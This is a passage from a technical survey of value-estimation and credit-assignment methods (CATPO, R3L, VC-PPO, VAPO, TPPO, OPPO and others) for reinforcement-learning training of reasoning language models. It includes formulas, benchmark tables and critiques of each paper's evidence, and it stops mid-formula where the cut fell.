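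CATPO searches the tree of solutions for the earliest point from which every branch fails. The policy then writes a critique of the partial solution at that point and uses it to write four corrected continuations. CATPO adds these to the tree as new branches and recalculates the values. The loss gives more weight to trees with mixed outcomes.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, CATPO averaged 37.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.6% for TreeRPO and 32.7% for GRPO. The lead over GRPO is weak evidence of better credit assignment, because GRPO sampled far fewer tokens per problem. It had eight rollouts of at most 1,152 tokens each, whereas a full TreeRPO tree has 512 leaves and up to 224,000 tokens, about 24 times GRPO's maximum.

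The repaired values also no longer reflect the current policy's chance of success. Suppose eight ordinary branches fail and two of the four corrected ones succeed. The point where they split gets a value of 2/12, or 0.17, although the policy might almost never succeed from there without a critique. The text leading up to that point then gets credit for help that won't be available at test time. But such a tree does give the model a correct continuation to learn from, which reweighting failed branches could not do.

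### Training only the part that differs

In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar retry but draw a different conclusion about the shared text. Their method is mainly for agents, which act over many turns in an environment such as a simulated household or an online shop. After each attempt, the model writes a diagnosis and names the turn where the attempt first went wrong. It then restarts from that turn with the diagnosis as guidance. For training, the program joins the original beginning to the new ending and removes the guidance, so the model has to learn to make the correction without it.

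The two attempts are identical up to the turn where the retry begins. R3L gives that shared beginning zero weight and trains only on what follows. This would be exactly right in Case B with a retry from token 300, because all tokens before the minus sign have zero advantage.

R3L needs the mask more than ordinary GRPO would, because its weights don't cancel on text shared by successful and failed attempts. It raises the weight of the best attempts to 3 so that a few successes can outweigh many failures. If half the group succeeds, a failure still has a weight of −1, so without the mask, the beginning shared by a failure and a successful retry would get a net weight of +2, regardless of how good that beginning is.

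Masking also discards information. As Shi and colleagues argue, the shared part can't show which of the two attempts is better. But if the rest of the group began differently and did much worse, the shared beginning deserves credit, and VinePPO and the tree methods would give it some.

The measured effect of the mask is small. Removing it from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered scores on eight of nine benchmarks by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points and left the ninth unchanged. Removing the retries had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy on grade-school problems from 72.1% to 56.2%. R3L's advantage therefore comes mostly from finding successful attempts. On multi-turn tasks, starting the retries from the middle also saved 28 to 34% of the turns.

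### Pooling rollouts that reached the same numbers

All these methods generate extra text from chosen points, whereas pooling uses only the rollouts already in the group. In GRPO, two rollouts share credit exactly only while their wording is identical, which seldom lasts long. Chen and colleagues propose two looser rules for treating prefixes as the same.

The first, Numca, reads only the numbers. At each point in a rollout, it collects all the integers, decimals and fractions so far. Its estimate of the value is the average final reward of all the rollouts of that problem that had reached the same collection of numbers:

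$$\hat V(s) = \frac{\text{sum of rewards of rollouts that reached the same numbers}}{\text{number of such rollouts}}$$

The estimate stays the same until the next new number appears. A lookup table is enough to calculate it, so it takes almost no compute. Numca should be good at catching arithmetic slips. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B wrote a 7 instead of a 3 while factoring 1,092, its rollout would have left the pool of correct factorizations at that digit.

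A solution can also reach the right numbers by a bad method, or use an equally good method that produces different numbers. The pools shrink as the text gets longer because rollouts have to match on every number so far. A rollout that is alone in its pool gets its own final reward as its value. If the program uses that value as the baseline, the weight is $R - R = 0$, and the rest of the rollout does not train the policy.

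### Pooling by hidden states

The second rule, Hista, does not need the text to contain numbers. It compares prefixes by the policy's hidden states, the vectors (lists of numbers) that the network computes internally at each token. Hista takes them from the last layer, smooths them along the text and keeps one at intervals, so each prefix becomes a short sequence of vectors.

To compare two prefixes, it takes each vector in the longer sequence, finds the distance to the nearest vector in the shorter one, and adds up these distances. Then it picks the $k$ nearest prefixes from rollouts of the same problem and averages their final rewards, giving closer ones more weight:

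$$\hat V(s) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i R_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{1}{\text{distance}(s, s_i)}$$

If three neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4 and only the nearest succeeded, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the estimate is 1/1.75 = 0.57. A plain average would be 0.33.

Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted average is no more biased than the plain one if nearby prefixes are more likely to end with the same reward. That assumption is weakest at a decisive token. Right after the lost minus sign in Case B, the two prefixes may be very close even though their values are 0.9 and 0.1. Hista would then mix their results until later text increased the distance between them. The rule as stated also allows a prefix to have neighbours from earlier or later in the same rollout. Unless the program excludes them, the rollout's own reward leaks into its baseline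 and shrinks its weights.

On the benchmark where the PPO critic was barely better than a group average, both rules did well in some subjects. The table shows the average absolute error for a 3-billion-parameter policy (lower is better). The last three rows use new continuations from each prefix.

| Estimate | Number-heavy maths | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
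| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| One continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Two continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Three continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

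Numca is the best of the low-compute methods where solutions contain many numbers. In other subjects it is close to the group average, and in science it is slightly worse. Hista beats the critic in every subject. It is about as accurate as sampling two new continuations per prefix, but sampling three is more accurate in every subject. These figures come from 40 rollouts per problem, and a group of eight would provide far fewer neighbours to choose from.

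The gains in training are modest. Adding Numca to GRPO raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks by a little over one percentage point. Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, and to two other whole-rollout methods, using models of up to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose in 19 of 21 comparisons, mostly by 0.5 to 1.7 points.

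One of the two exceptions was GSPO, which adjusts the update for a whole response and so fits badly with separate values for each token. The other was Qwen3-1.7B, where accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues attribute that drop partly to the randomness of training. Randomness of that size could also explain several of the smaller gains, but it is unlikely to explain so many results in the same direction.

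## Training recipes that keep a value network from failing

Some researchers keep the value network, rather than replacing it with branching or pooling, and attribute its failures to how it is trained. For *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with ordinary PPO. The model's responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and its accuracy fell. The researchers traced the collapse to starting the value network as a copy of a reward model and setting λ to 0.95, two practices carried over from chatbot training.

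### A critic that scores unfinished text too low

A reward model is trained only on the score at the final token of a complete response, and it tends to score earlier tokens lower because the text there is incomplete. A critic copied from a reward model therefore gives values that tend to rise over a rollout, even though the true chance of success doesn't rise on average.

The advantage estimate adds up these false rises. Suppose the prediction climbs by 0.001 per token. At λ = 0.95, the weights on successive changes add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the advantage of a token far from the end is 0.02 too high. Yuan and colleagues found that the excess was largest for the earliest tokens, and they conclude that it taught the policy to write short responses. This probably happens because tokens that bring a response closer to its conclusion make the text look more complete, which raises the critic's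 prediction, so PPO reinforces them whether or not the conclusion is right.

The bias needs both habits, since λ = 1 would keep the false rises from biasing the update.

### A final reward that fades

With λ = 0.95, the final reward reaches a token 100 steps back at 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6% of its strength, and a token 1,000 steps back at practically none (5 × 10⁻²³). This would do little harm if the critic were accurate, because changes in its predictions would then supply the right credit. But ordinary PPO also uses λ to build the critic's training target:

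$$V^{\text{target}}(s_t) = V_\phi(s_t) + \hat{A}_t$$

At λ = 1, the target is the actual reward $R$. At λ = 0.95, the target for a token 1,000 steps from the end is almost entirely a blend of the critic's own predictions for roughly the next hundred tokens, so errors the critic inherited from the reward model can last a long time.

### VC-PPO

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, Value-Calibrated PPO or VC-PPO, works like this:

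1. Freeze the policy, let it write rollouts, and train the critic to predict their final rewards (λ = 1).
2. Continue until the critic's loss and explained variance show that it has converged.
3. Save this critic and start the reinforcement learning runs from it.
4. During those runs, keep λ = 1 for the critic's targets but use a smaller λ, such as 0.95 or 0.99, for the policy's advantages.

Yuan and colleagues justify the two separate settings by arguing that the critic tolerates noise better than the policy does.

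They report a rise from 5.6% to 49.0% on AIME problems, but the first figure comes from training with a context of 8,000 tokens and the second from training with 16,000. At 8,000 tokens, the results were:

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| Pretrained critic, no separate λ | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

With the longer context, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%.

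The run without separate settings seems to have used λ = 1 for both networks, since its AIME scores match those of a run with that setting elsewhere in the paper. If so, the drop from 41.9% to 29.4% measures the effect of noisier policy updates, not of the fading reward. With other values of the policy's λ, the AIME score was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99.

Other groups prefer λ = 1 for the policy. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports stable PPO training at λ = 1 and erratic response lengths at 0.95. *Start Classifying* (2026) also found λ = 1 best for the policy, even with a pretrained critic. The best setting probably depends on how accurately the critic estimates changes in value from one step to the next.

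### How to pretrain a critic

Pretraining the critic for 100 steps worked better than for 50 or 150. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the AIME score was 30.1% with 100 pretraining steps, 20.6% with 50 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining caused overfitting. The evidence for this is thin, because the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was practically the same with 100 and 150 pretraining steps.

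Pretraining the critic also helps with agents. *T1* (2026) studies models that carry out long tasks through a command line. Without pretraining, the critic's explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. With pretraining, it settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

*S3AC* notes that the usual pretraining data contains few long, correct responses because the initial policy rarely writes them. It therefore pools rollouts from policies of different strengths. The pooled labels don't describe the success rate of any one policy, so the critic has to adapt once training begins.

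The same paper describes how gradient clipping can leave the critic's pretrained network with almost no update. For a prediction error $e$, the gradient for the value head, the critic's new output layer, is $e$ times the hidden state. The gradient entering the pretrained network is $e$ times the head's weights, which are small. Clipping usually shrinks all gradients together when their combined size exceeds 1. If the head's gradient has size 50 and the pretrained network's has size 0.5, clipping divides both by about 50. S3AC raises the limit to 10 and starts the head with very small weights.

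Newer recipes also give the critic a higher learning rate than the policy. The critic's rate is twice the policy's in the recipe by Yuan and colleagues, 5 times in S3AC, 10 times in the long critic run by Li and colleagues, and 15 times in T1.

### VAPO and the length of a response

A month after VC-PPO, the ByteDance team extended it. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added a λ for the policy that depends on the response's length $l$:

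$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

The weights on successive changes in predicted value then add up to about $\alpha l$, or 5% of the response's length. This gives the usual λ = 0.95 for 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 tokens, and 0.998 for 10,000 tokens.

VAPO also changes parts of PPO other than the critic. It lets token probabilities rise by up to 28% before clipping, instead of 20%, and gives every token in the batch equal weight. An extra loss trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses. Each batch contains 16 responses to each of 512 problems, instead of one response to each of 8,192 problems.

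The full recipe scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5% for ordinary PPO and 50% for DAPO. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60 to 61%. Yue and colleagues then removed one change at a time:

| Change removed | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Critic pretraining | 11% |
| Separate λ for critic and policy | 33% |
| Length-dependent λ | 45% |
| Looser upper clipping limit | 46% |
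| Equal token weights | 53% |
| Imitation of correct responses | 54% |
| Several responses per problem | 55% |

Pretraining matters most by far, and without it the policy collapsed much as it did under ordinary PPO. The points lost by removing each change in the table add up to 123, but the whole recipe gained only 55 over PPO. The changes therefore depend on one another, and the points lost by removing one don't measure what it would add to ordinary PPO.

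Shao and Cheng object that adjusting λ can't create credit for individual steps if the critic's predictions don't already contain it. They expect neighbouring predictions early in a long response to differ so little that noise hides the difference. They also describe VAPO's advantages on long responses as close to those at λ = 1, because λ itself approaches 1. However, the number of tokens grows at the same rate. The strength with which the final reward reaches the first token is

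$$\lambda^{l} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}\right)^{l} \approx e^{-1/\alpha} = e^{-20} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9},$$

whatever the length. In a 10,000-token response, the reward fades to 5% of its strength about 1,500 tokens from the end, compared with about 60 tokens at λ = 0.95. Credit for the first 85% of the response still comes almost entirely from the critic, which makes the objection stronger than Shao and Cheng suggest. S3AC uses the same formula with α = 1.5, so the first token receives about half of the final reward's strength.

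### Two small critics

A critic as large as the policy takes a lot of memory. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried much smaller critics in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters worked for training a policy with 8 billion, though less well than a full-size critic. Averaging two small critics hardly helped at first, because both started from the same pretrained model, trained on the same rollouts, and made nearly identical predictions.

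AsyPPO makes the critics differ by dividing the data. Both critics train on every problem, but each gets half of the responses to it, although the paper's summary mentions separate sets of prompts. The advantage estimate uses the average of their predictions. AsyPPO also skips the policy update for the 20% of tokens on which the critics agree most, and it excludes the 20% on which they disagree most from a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied.

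In AsyPPO, two critics with 1.7 billion parameters each successfully guided a policy with 14 billion, while a single critic of that size failed. Using more than two brought no comparable gain. AsyPPO beat ordinary PPO by more than 6% with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% with larger ones, and it used about 20% less peak memory.

It is unclear how much of this comes from better values. In one test with the 4-billion-parameter policy, skipping the tokens on which the critics agreed added about 6 points, roughly AsyPPO's lead over PPO at that size. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the critics, but if both rely on a problem's difficulty, averaging does not correct that weakness.

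### Classification instead of squared error

Another change concerns the critic's loss. Squared error has the right optimum, but a network may reach it more easily by classification. HL-Gauss PPO, the method in *Start Classifying*, divides the range of possible values into 101 bins with centres $z_i$. The critic gives each bin a probability $p_i$. The target $q_i$ is a narrow bell curve around the reward, spread over neighbouring bins, and training minimises the cross-entropy:

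$$L = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i, \qquad V_\phi(s) = \sum_i p_i z_i$$

If 70% of the probability lies near 1 and 30% near 0, the predicted value is about 0.7. The rest of PPO stays the same.

The idea comes from game-playing systems. In tests on Atari games, *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that HL-Gauss lost less performance than squared error as reward noise increased. This is encouraging for reasoning models, whose labels are very noisy, but the advantage disappeared when the games themselves were random.

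With a 7-billion-parameter model on five mathematics competitions, the results were:

| Critic's training target | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| Two bins, right or wrong | 15.50% | 45.67% |
| All probability in one of many bins | 14.86% | 43.55% |
| Probability split between two neighbouring bins | 17.55% | 45.00% |
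| Bell curve (HL-Gauss) | 18.74% | 48.06% |

At λ = 1 every reward is 0 or 1, so a two-bin critic can represent the same predictions as a 101-bin critic. So the higher average accuracy must come from how the smoothed targets affect learning, or from chance differences between training runs.

HL-Gauss also improved calibration. On prefixes whose success rates were measured from 256 continuations each, its error was 19.4% lower than the squared-error critic's. The difference was largest where success was unlikely, because the squared-error critic greatly overestimated the chance of success there.

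### Is the policy update to blame?

In Li and colleagues' early runs, the policy's entropy either collapsed towards zero or kept rising. They attribute this to something other than the critic. Both failures became much rarer when they took one gradient step on each full batch of rollouts, instead of several steps on smaller parts of it.

Li and colleagues compared 74 runs of at least 60 steps. Training failed in 23 of the 29 runs with several updates per batch and in 8 of the 45 runs with a single update. Those 8 all used batches of 256 or 512 rollouts, and none of the 25 single-update runs with 1,024 rollouts per batch failed. With a single update, the policy is still the one that generated the batch, so PPO's clipping never takes effect. They conclude that the stability comes from small steps averaged over many rollouts.

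The runs also differed in their starting policy, length limit and reward. Most importantly, the stable group with 1,024 rollouts was also the one that used the final version of the reward. The test also covers only entropy, and several runs counted as stable even though their accuracy rose and then fell.

Several updates per batch can work. S3AC takes eight policy steps on each batch, and the AsyPPO experiments used each rollout four times.

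Limiting training to a single update per batch doesn't always keep it stable. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model only on rollouts from its current version, but with ordinary PPO, reward still dropped repeatedly on programming problems. Those runs used 512 rollouts per batch, so a larger batch might have helped. But changing how the critic was trained also helped, which is hard to explain if the policy update is the only cause of the drops.

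One of these changes concerns rollouts that hit the length limit, which developers often leave out of training because their rewards are noisy. If the critic never trains on them, it learns the success rate among finished rollouts, and Zhou and colleagues prove that an idealised policy update then maximises that rate. Suppose a policy finishes 50% of its rollouts and gets 60% of those right, for an overall success rate of 30%. If it later finishes only 10% and gets 90% of those right, the training objective improves, but the overall success rate falls to 9%. In their experiment, the share of unfinished rollouts climbed towards 100%. EasyPPO therefore leaves unfinished rollouts out of the policy update but keeps them in the critic's training.

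EasyPPO also scales down the critic's loss on problems with highly variable rewards, and it updates the critic on smaller batches so that one extreme gradient affects fewer rollouts. It was the only method in the comparison that stayed stable in programming, mathematics and web search, though each method was run only once per task. Its best mathematics score was only 2.28% higher than PPO's in relative terms, so stability was the larger benefit.

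### A frozen critic as the only reward

Li and colleagues then replaced the verifier with a frozen critic from a long PPO run. They used the critic's prediction at the last token of each rollout as the reward. They call this Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO).

The critic's raw prediction failed as a reward. The critic was biased against long responses, so the policy could raise its reward by writing less. Responses shrank by 73% within 100 steps, and accuracy on test problems fell by 17 percentage points.

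RFPO removes this length bias in two steps. First, it sorts 512 rollouts into ten groups by length. In each group it measures how far the average score of correct rollouts departs from the average for all correct ones, does the same for incorrect rollouts, and takes the mean of the two. Comparing rollouts with the same outcome preserves the real tendency of long responses to be wrong more often. RFPO then subtracts this offset, $b(\ell)$ for length $\ell$, and applies a threshold:

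$$\hat r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } V_\phi(s_T) - b(\ell) > 0.5215\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold gives a reward of 1 to the same share of rollouts as the verifier does. The two agreed on 93.4% of the 512 rollouts used for fitting.

The threshold was essential for stable training. With the corrected score itself as the reward, one run reached 29.2% on the 2026 AIME, above the 25.0% peak of PPO with a verifier. It then fell to 16.2% as responses grew long enough to hit the length limit, and the average response eventually stated its answer 68 times. With the threshold, scoring further above the cutoff earns a response no extra reward, and three runs remained stable for more than 300 steps.

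After 300 steps, RFPO averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for PPO with a verifier. Both started from a policy that scored 40.0%, so RFPO had only a small improvement to match. By step 300, the frozen reward had also become too lenient, accepting 4.5 to 5.4 percentage points more rollouts than the verifier did.

RFPO used 281 GPU-hours and PPO used 388. But producing the critic and the starting policy had already taken 901 GPU-hours and 563,200 rollouts with verified answers, so RFPO saves labels and computation only if developers can reuse the critic.

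### Stable training and the ranking of attempts

After Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic, response lengths no longer collapsed. But a critic can be free of position bias without being able to tell apart attempts at the same problem. If it predicts each problem's success rate at every token, its predictions don't falsely rise along the text, and it also scores well on explained variance, which VC-PPO uses to decide when pretraining is complete.

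With λ below 1, such a critic would give almost all of a long response no credit. But VC-PPO reached 41.3% with λ = 0.95 for the policy, a setting at which the final reward hardly reaches tokens before the last hundred. This is indirect evidence that the estimates of its 32-billion-parameter critic reflected the reasoning to some extent, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test how well the critic ranked attempts at the same problem.

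Direct measurements of the critic are less encouraging. In the TPPO study's frozen-policy test, which resembles VC-PPO's pretraining, the critic's sign accuracy stayed near chance even with a classification loss. Yet Wang and colleagues found that this loss raised the policy's accuracy in PPO training. A recipe can therefore improve the policy without measurably improving how well the critic's estimates track the reasoning.

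The HL-Gauss results suggest the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME, the squared-error critic's average advantages were −0.597 for failed rollouts and +0.227 for successful ones. At λ = 1, these correspond to average predictions of 0.60 and 0.77. HL-Gauss had average advantages of about −0.46 and +0.46, which correspond to predictions of 0.46 and 0.54. It corrected the excessive optimism, but the gap between successful and failed rollouts shrank from 0.18 to 0.08. The smaller gap gives no evidence that HL-Gauss ranks rollouts better, though it doesn't necessarily rank them worse, because the order of the scores could be the same.

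EasyPPO's weighting could make ranking harder for the critic to learn. With 16 responses per problem, a group whose responses all have the same outcome gets four times the weight of a group that is half right. But the critic can learn to distinguish responses to the same problem only from groups with both outcomes.

Stability may still help indirectly, because the critic that Li and colleagues trained kept getting better at ranking attempts the longer it trained.

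## Redesigning the value network

Even with better training recipes, the critic reads each prefix in a single pass, outputs one number, and learns about the policy only from 0-or-1 labels. Several designs from 2026 change this task by building each prediction on the previous one, letting the critic reason in writing, or giving it information that the policy doesn't have.

### TPPO: adding up evidence token by token

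Neighbouring prefixes differ by only one token, but an ordinary critic predicts their values separately. Wang and colleagues designed Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) so that the critic makes each prediction by updating the previous one.

The update follows from Bayes' rule, which describes how a probability should change when new evidence arrives. Here, the evidence is the token that the policy has just written. Let $P(a \mid s, R=1)$ be the probability of token $a$ among continuations of prefix $s$ that end in a correct answer, and $P(a \mid s, R=0)$ its probability among those that fail. Then

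$$V(s_{t+1}) = \frac{V(s_t)\,P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{V(s_t)\,P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1) + (1-V(s_t))\,P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The denominator cancels, and each token multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

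In Case B, where half the rollouts lose a minus sign at token 300, nine in ten successful rollouts keep the sign, compared with one in ten failed ones. Keeping the sign therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. It raises the odds of success from 1 to 9, and so the value from 0.5 to 0.9. Losing the sign has a ratio of 1/9 and lowers the value to 0.1. A token that is equally common in successful and failed rollouts, like every token of the shared derivation in Case A, has a ratio of 1 and leaves the value unchanged.

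The same evidence changes the value less when the outcome is nearly certain. A token with a ratio of 9 raises a value of 0.01 only to 0.08.

TPPO's critic has the same form. At each position the network outputs a number $f_\phi(s_i)$, and the critic adds up all the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\hat V_t = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

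The critic's first output represents the log-odds of success from the prompt alone, and each later output represents the evidence from one token. The critic learns from final rewards with a binary cross-entropy loss at every position, and it needs no extra rollouts or step labels.

Summing changes what the critic can easily learn but not what it can represent, because any series of predictions between 0 and 1 can be written in this form. If a solution drops a minus sign, for example, an ordinary critic has to account for the mistake again at every later token. TPPO's critic can account for it once, and the sum carries that adjustment forward.

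Each output's training signal is the total error of the predictions that include it. In a 1,000-token rollout, the output for token 300 receives errors from about 700 predictions, and the output for token 950 from about 50. Late mistakes therefore still contribute little to the critic's training.

### Large gains, slightly better tracking

TPPO's gains over PPO are among the largest that any redesigned critic has shown. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks:

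| Policy | Rollouts per problem | GRPO | PPO | TPPO | Gain over PPO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.6% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | – | 37.4% | 44.9% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | – | 54.0% | 64.1% | 10.1 |

But TPPO's critic is only slightly better than an ordinary critic at following changes in value. In the frozen-policy test by Wang and colleagues, it predicted the direction of change correctly 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. On changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.94% and 51.14%.

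When the policy and critic trained together, the difference was larger, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints, partly because PPO's critic got worse. TPPO's critic finished at about 52.7%.

Better credit for individual tokens probably explains only part of the gain in accuracy, because the main runs used λ = 1. At that setting, a better critic can make the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction.

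TPPO may help mainly by keeping training stable, since its predictions, unlike an ordinary critic's, can't leave the range from 0 to 1. Qi and colleagues tested the effect of bounding predictions separately at λ = 0.99. With an unbounded critic, predictions left the range and training became unstable, and squeezing them into the range fixed the problem. In the TPPO study, an ordinary critic with bounded predictions and the cross-entropy loss also beat plain PPO but did worse than TPPO. Summing alone wasn't enough, since a summing critic trained on squared error deteriorated early.

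PPO was also a weak baseline in some comparisons. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 61.9% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench before training, 57.6% after PPO and 73.1% after TPPO. The 4.3-point drop under PPO accounts for more than a quarter of TPPO's 15.5-point lead. With Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, TPPO scored 19.9%, PPO 16.3% and GRPO 19.0%, so TPPO led PPO by 3.6 points but GRPO by only 0.9.

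The study also found that, from the second checkpoint on, the signs of TPPO's advantages agreed with those calculated from Monte Carlo values 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the signs of PPO's advantages did. This is weak evidence that TPPO's critic predicts values better, because at λ = 1 the advantage is $R - \hat V_t$, which is positive for every success and negative for every failure as long as the prediction lies strictly between 0 and 1. A critic that always predicted 0.5 would have scored as well as TPPO's on the same rollouts.

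For such a critic, the signs can disagree only where every continuation had the same outcome as the original rollout, which makes the Monte Carlo advantage zero. TPPO's policy produced fewer of these prefixes. At the last checkpoint, the Monte Carlo value changed in 67.6% of the stretches in TPPO's rollouts and 48.6% of those in PPO's, a difference of 19.0 points. The difference in how often the advantage signs agreed was 19.4 points, and the two differences are also close at the other checkpoints.

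The critic's outputs also suggest that it doesn't single out decisive tokens. Raising the value from 0.5 to 0.9 at one token requires an output of 2.2. Wang and colleagues report that the outputs after the first averaged −0.0005, with a standard deviation of 0.0021. If these figures describe individual tokens, an output of 2.2 could occur at most about once in a million tokens, so the critic would have to spread such a rise over roughly a thousand tokens.

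The value network's first prediction was about 0.49 for nearly every problem, however hard the problem was. In a version with a separate output layer for the first prediction, that prediction varied much more, but training was less stable.

Still, some of the improvement in tracking seems real. Sign accuracy ignores the size of a change, so it can miss improvement on large changes. On AIME problems, TPPO's average error was lower than PPO's at every position measured. TPPO also kept its lead when the policy's λ was 0. In that test, the critic trained for 200 steps before the policy started, and all tokens in a segment shared one weight.

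### OPPO: the same sum without a trained critic

The likelihood ratios can also come from a language model that has been told the correct answer. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, use this idea to track a rollout's value without training a critic. The full name is Oracle-Prompted Policy Optimization, and it works like this:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts. If $k$ are correct, the starting value is $(k+1)/(G+2)$, or 0.3 for two correct rollouts out of eight.
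2. A scoring model, which can be the policy itself, reads each rollout with and without the correct answer in the prompt. The evidence from a token is the logarithm of its probability with the answer divided by its probability without it, limited to the range from −3 to 3.
3. The program adds the evidence to the running log-odds. The resulting change in value is the token's raw advantage.
4. The token's weight takes its size from the raw advantage and its sign from the whole rollout, positive if the rollout beat the group average and negative otherwise. The program then normalises the weights across the group.

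For small amounts of evidence $e_t$, the raw advantage is approximately

$$A_t \approx V_t\,(1-V_t)\,e_t.$$

The same evidence therefore counts about 25 times as much when the value is 0.5 as when it is 0.01. Related methods, which train a policy to imitate a copy of itself that is given the answer, use the same evidence but weight it equally regardless of the value.

OPPO's evidence only approximates the true likelihood ratio. It uses the token's probability when the model is given the answer in place of its probability in successful rollouts, and the token's ordinary probability in place of its probability in failed ones. In Case B, even a perfect scoring model would give the kept sign a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 instead of 9, and the value would rise to 0.64 instead of 0.9. Multiplying the value by the ratio, which is another form of Bayes' rule, would give the correct value, 0.5 × 1.8 =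 0.9. But with imperfect scores that product could exceed 1, while a sum of log-odds always converts to a valid probability.

A real scoring model has a harder task because the final answer doesn't immediately show which sign is right at token 300, so the model would have to work that out in one pass. It may also give higher scores to text that merely resembles the answer.

The results for a 4-billion-parameter policy show how far the evidence can be trusted:

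| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 46.4% |
| SDPO, which imitates a copy with extra information | 74.6% | 48.2% |
| OPPO, policy as scoring model | 76.0% | 49.5% |
| OPPO without the running value | 74.5% | 46.8% |
| OPPO without signs from the rollout's result | 71.8% | 43.0% |
| OPPO, 32-billion-parameter scoring model | 77.4% | 51.3% |

When Li and colleagues kept the signs of the raw advantages instead of forcing them to match the rollout's result, accuracy fell below GRPO's. Training reward rose quickly, then declined after about 150 steps. If the raw advantages were accurate, forcing their signs would do harm, because a good step in a failed rollout should get a positive weight. So the raw advantages are useful for judging how much a token matters, but their signs don't reliably show whether it helped or hurt.

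OPPO uses the rollout's result to decide whether to raise or lower each token's probability, which brings back an error of whole-rollout comparison. If a rollout correctly keeps a minus sign but fails later, OPPO makes that minus sign less likely, and the reduction is especially strong if OPPO has rated the token as important. Groups with equal rewards also still provide no training signal.

OPPO's gains over GRPO were largest on long responses. On MATH-500 responses of more than 1,024 tokens, OPPO's accuracy was 62.8% and GRPO's was 52.0%, while on responses of up to 256 tokens the two were within a percentage point. This fits the idea that equal weights waste more of the update on long text. But the two methods' responses differ in length, so their groups of long responses may not cover the same problems.

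The running value ended close to the actual reward in 200 MATH-500 attempts, with an average difference of 0.007. This is an easy test because a model that has been given the correct answer can recognise a wrong one when it appears. Li and colleagues also found the running value well calibrated a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, but calibration doesn't measure how well the value distinguishes between attempts at the same problem.

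The AIME scores need some caution. In a separate set of results for Qwen3-4B, GRPO scores 26.7% and OPPO 31.7% on AIME 2024, far below those in the table, even though the MATH-500 scores are almost the same. OPPO is ahead in both sets.

### GenAC: a critic that reasons in writing

According to the expressiveness argument, a critic needs more sequential computation than one pass allows. It could get that computation by writing out its reasoning, as the policy does. Shan and colleagues built such a critic in a method called Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC). The critic keeps the language model's ordinary output layer. It reads the problem and the partial solution, writes about how hard the problem is and how well the attempt is going, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. That number divided by 10 is the predicted value.

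The program gets a score at the end of each segment, about every 120 tokens, and all the tokens in a segment share it. The prompt also includes the policy's size and its recent average success rate, for example, 8 billion parameters and 0.29.

Training has three stages. The critic first imitates reasoning that GPT-5 wrote about 12,800 partial solutions. It then trains by reinforcement learning on rollouts from a frozen policy, with the reward

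$$1 - (R - \hat v)^2,$$

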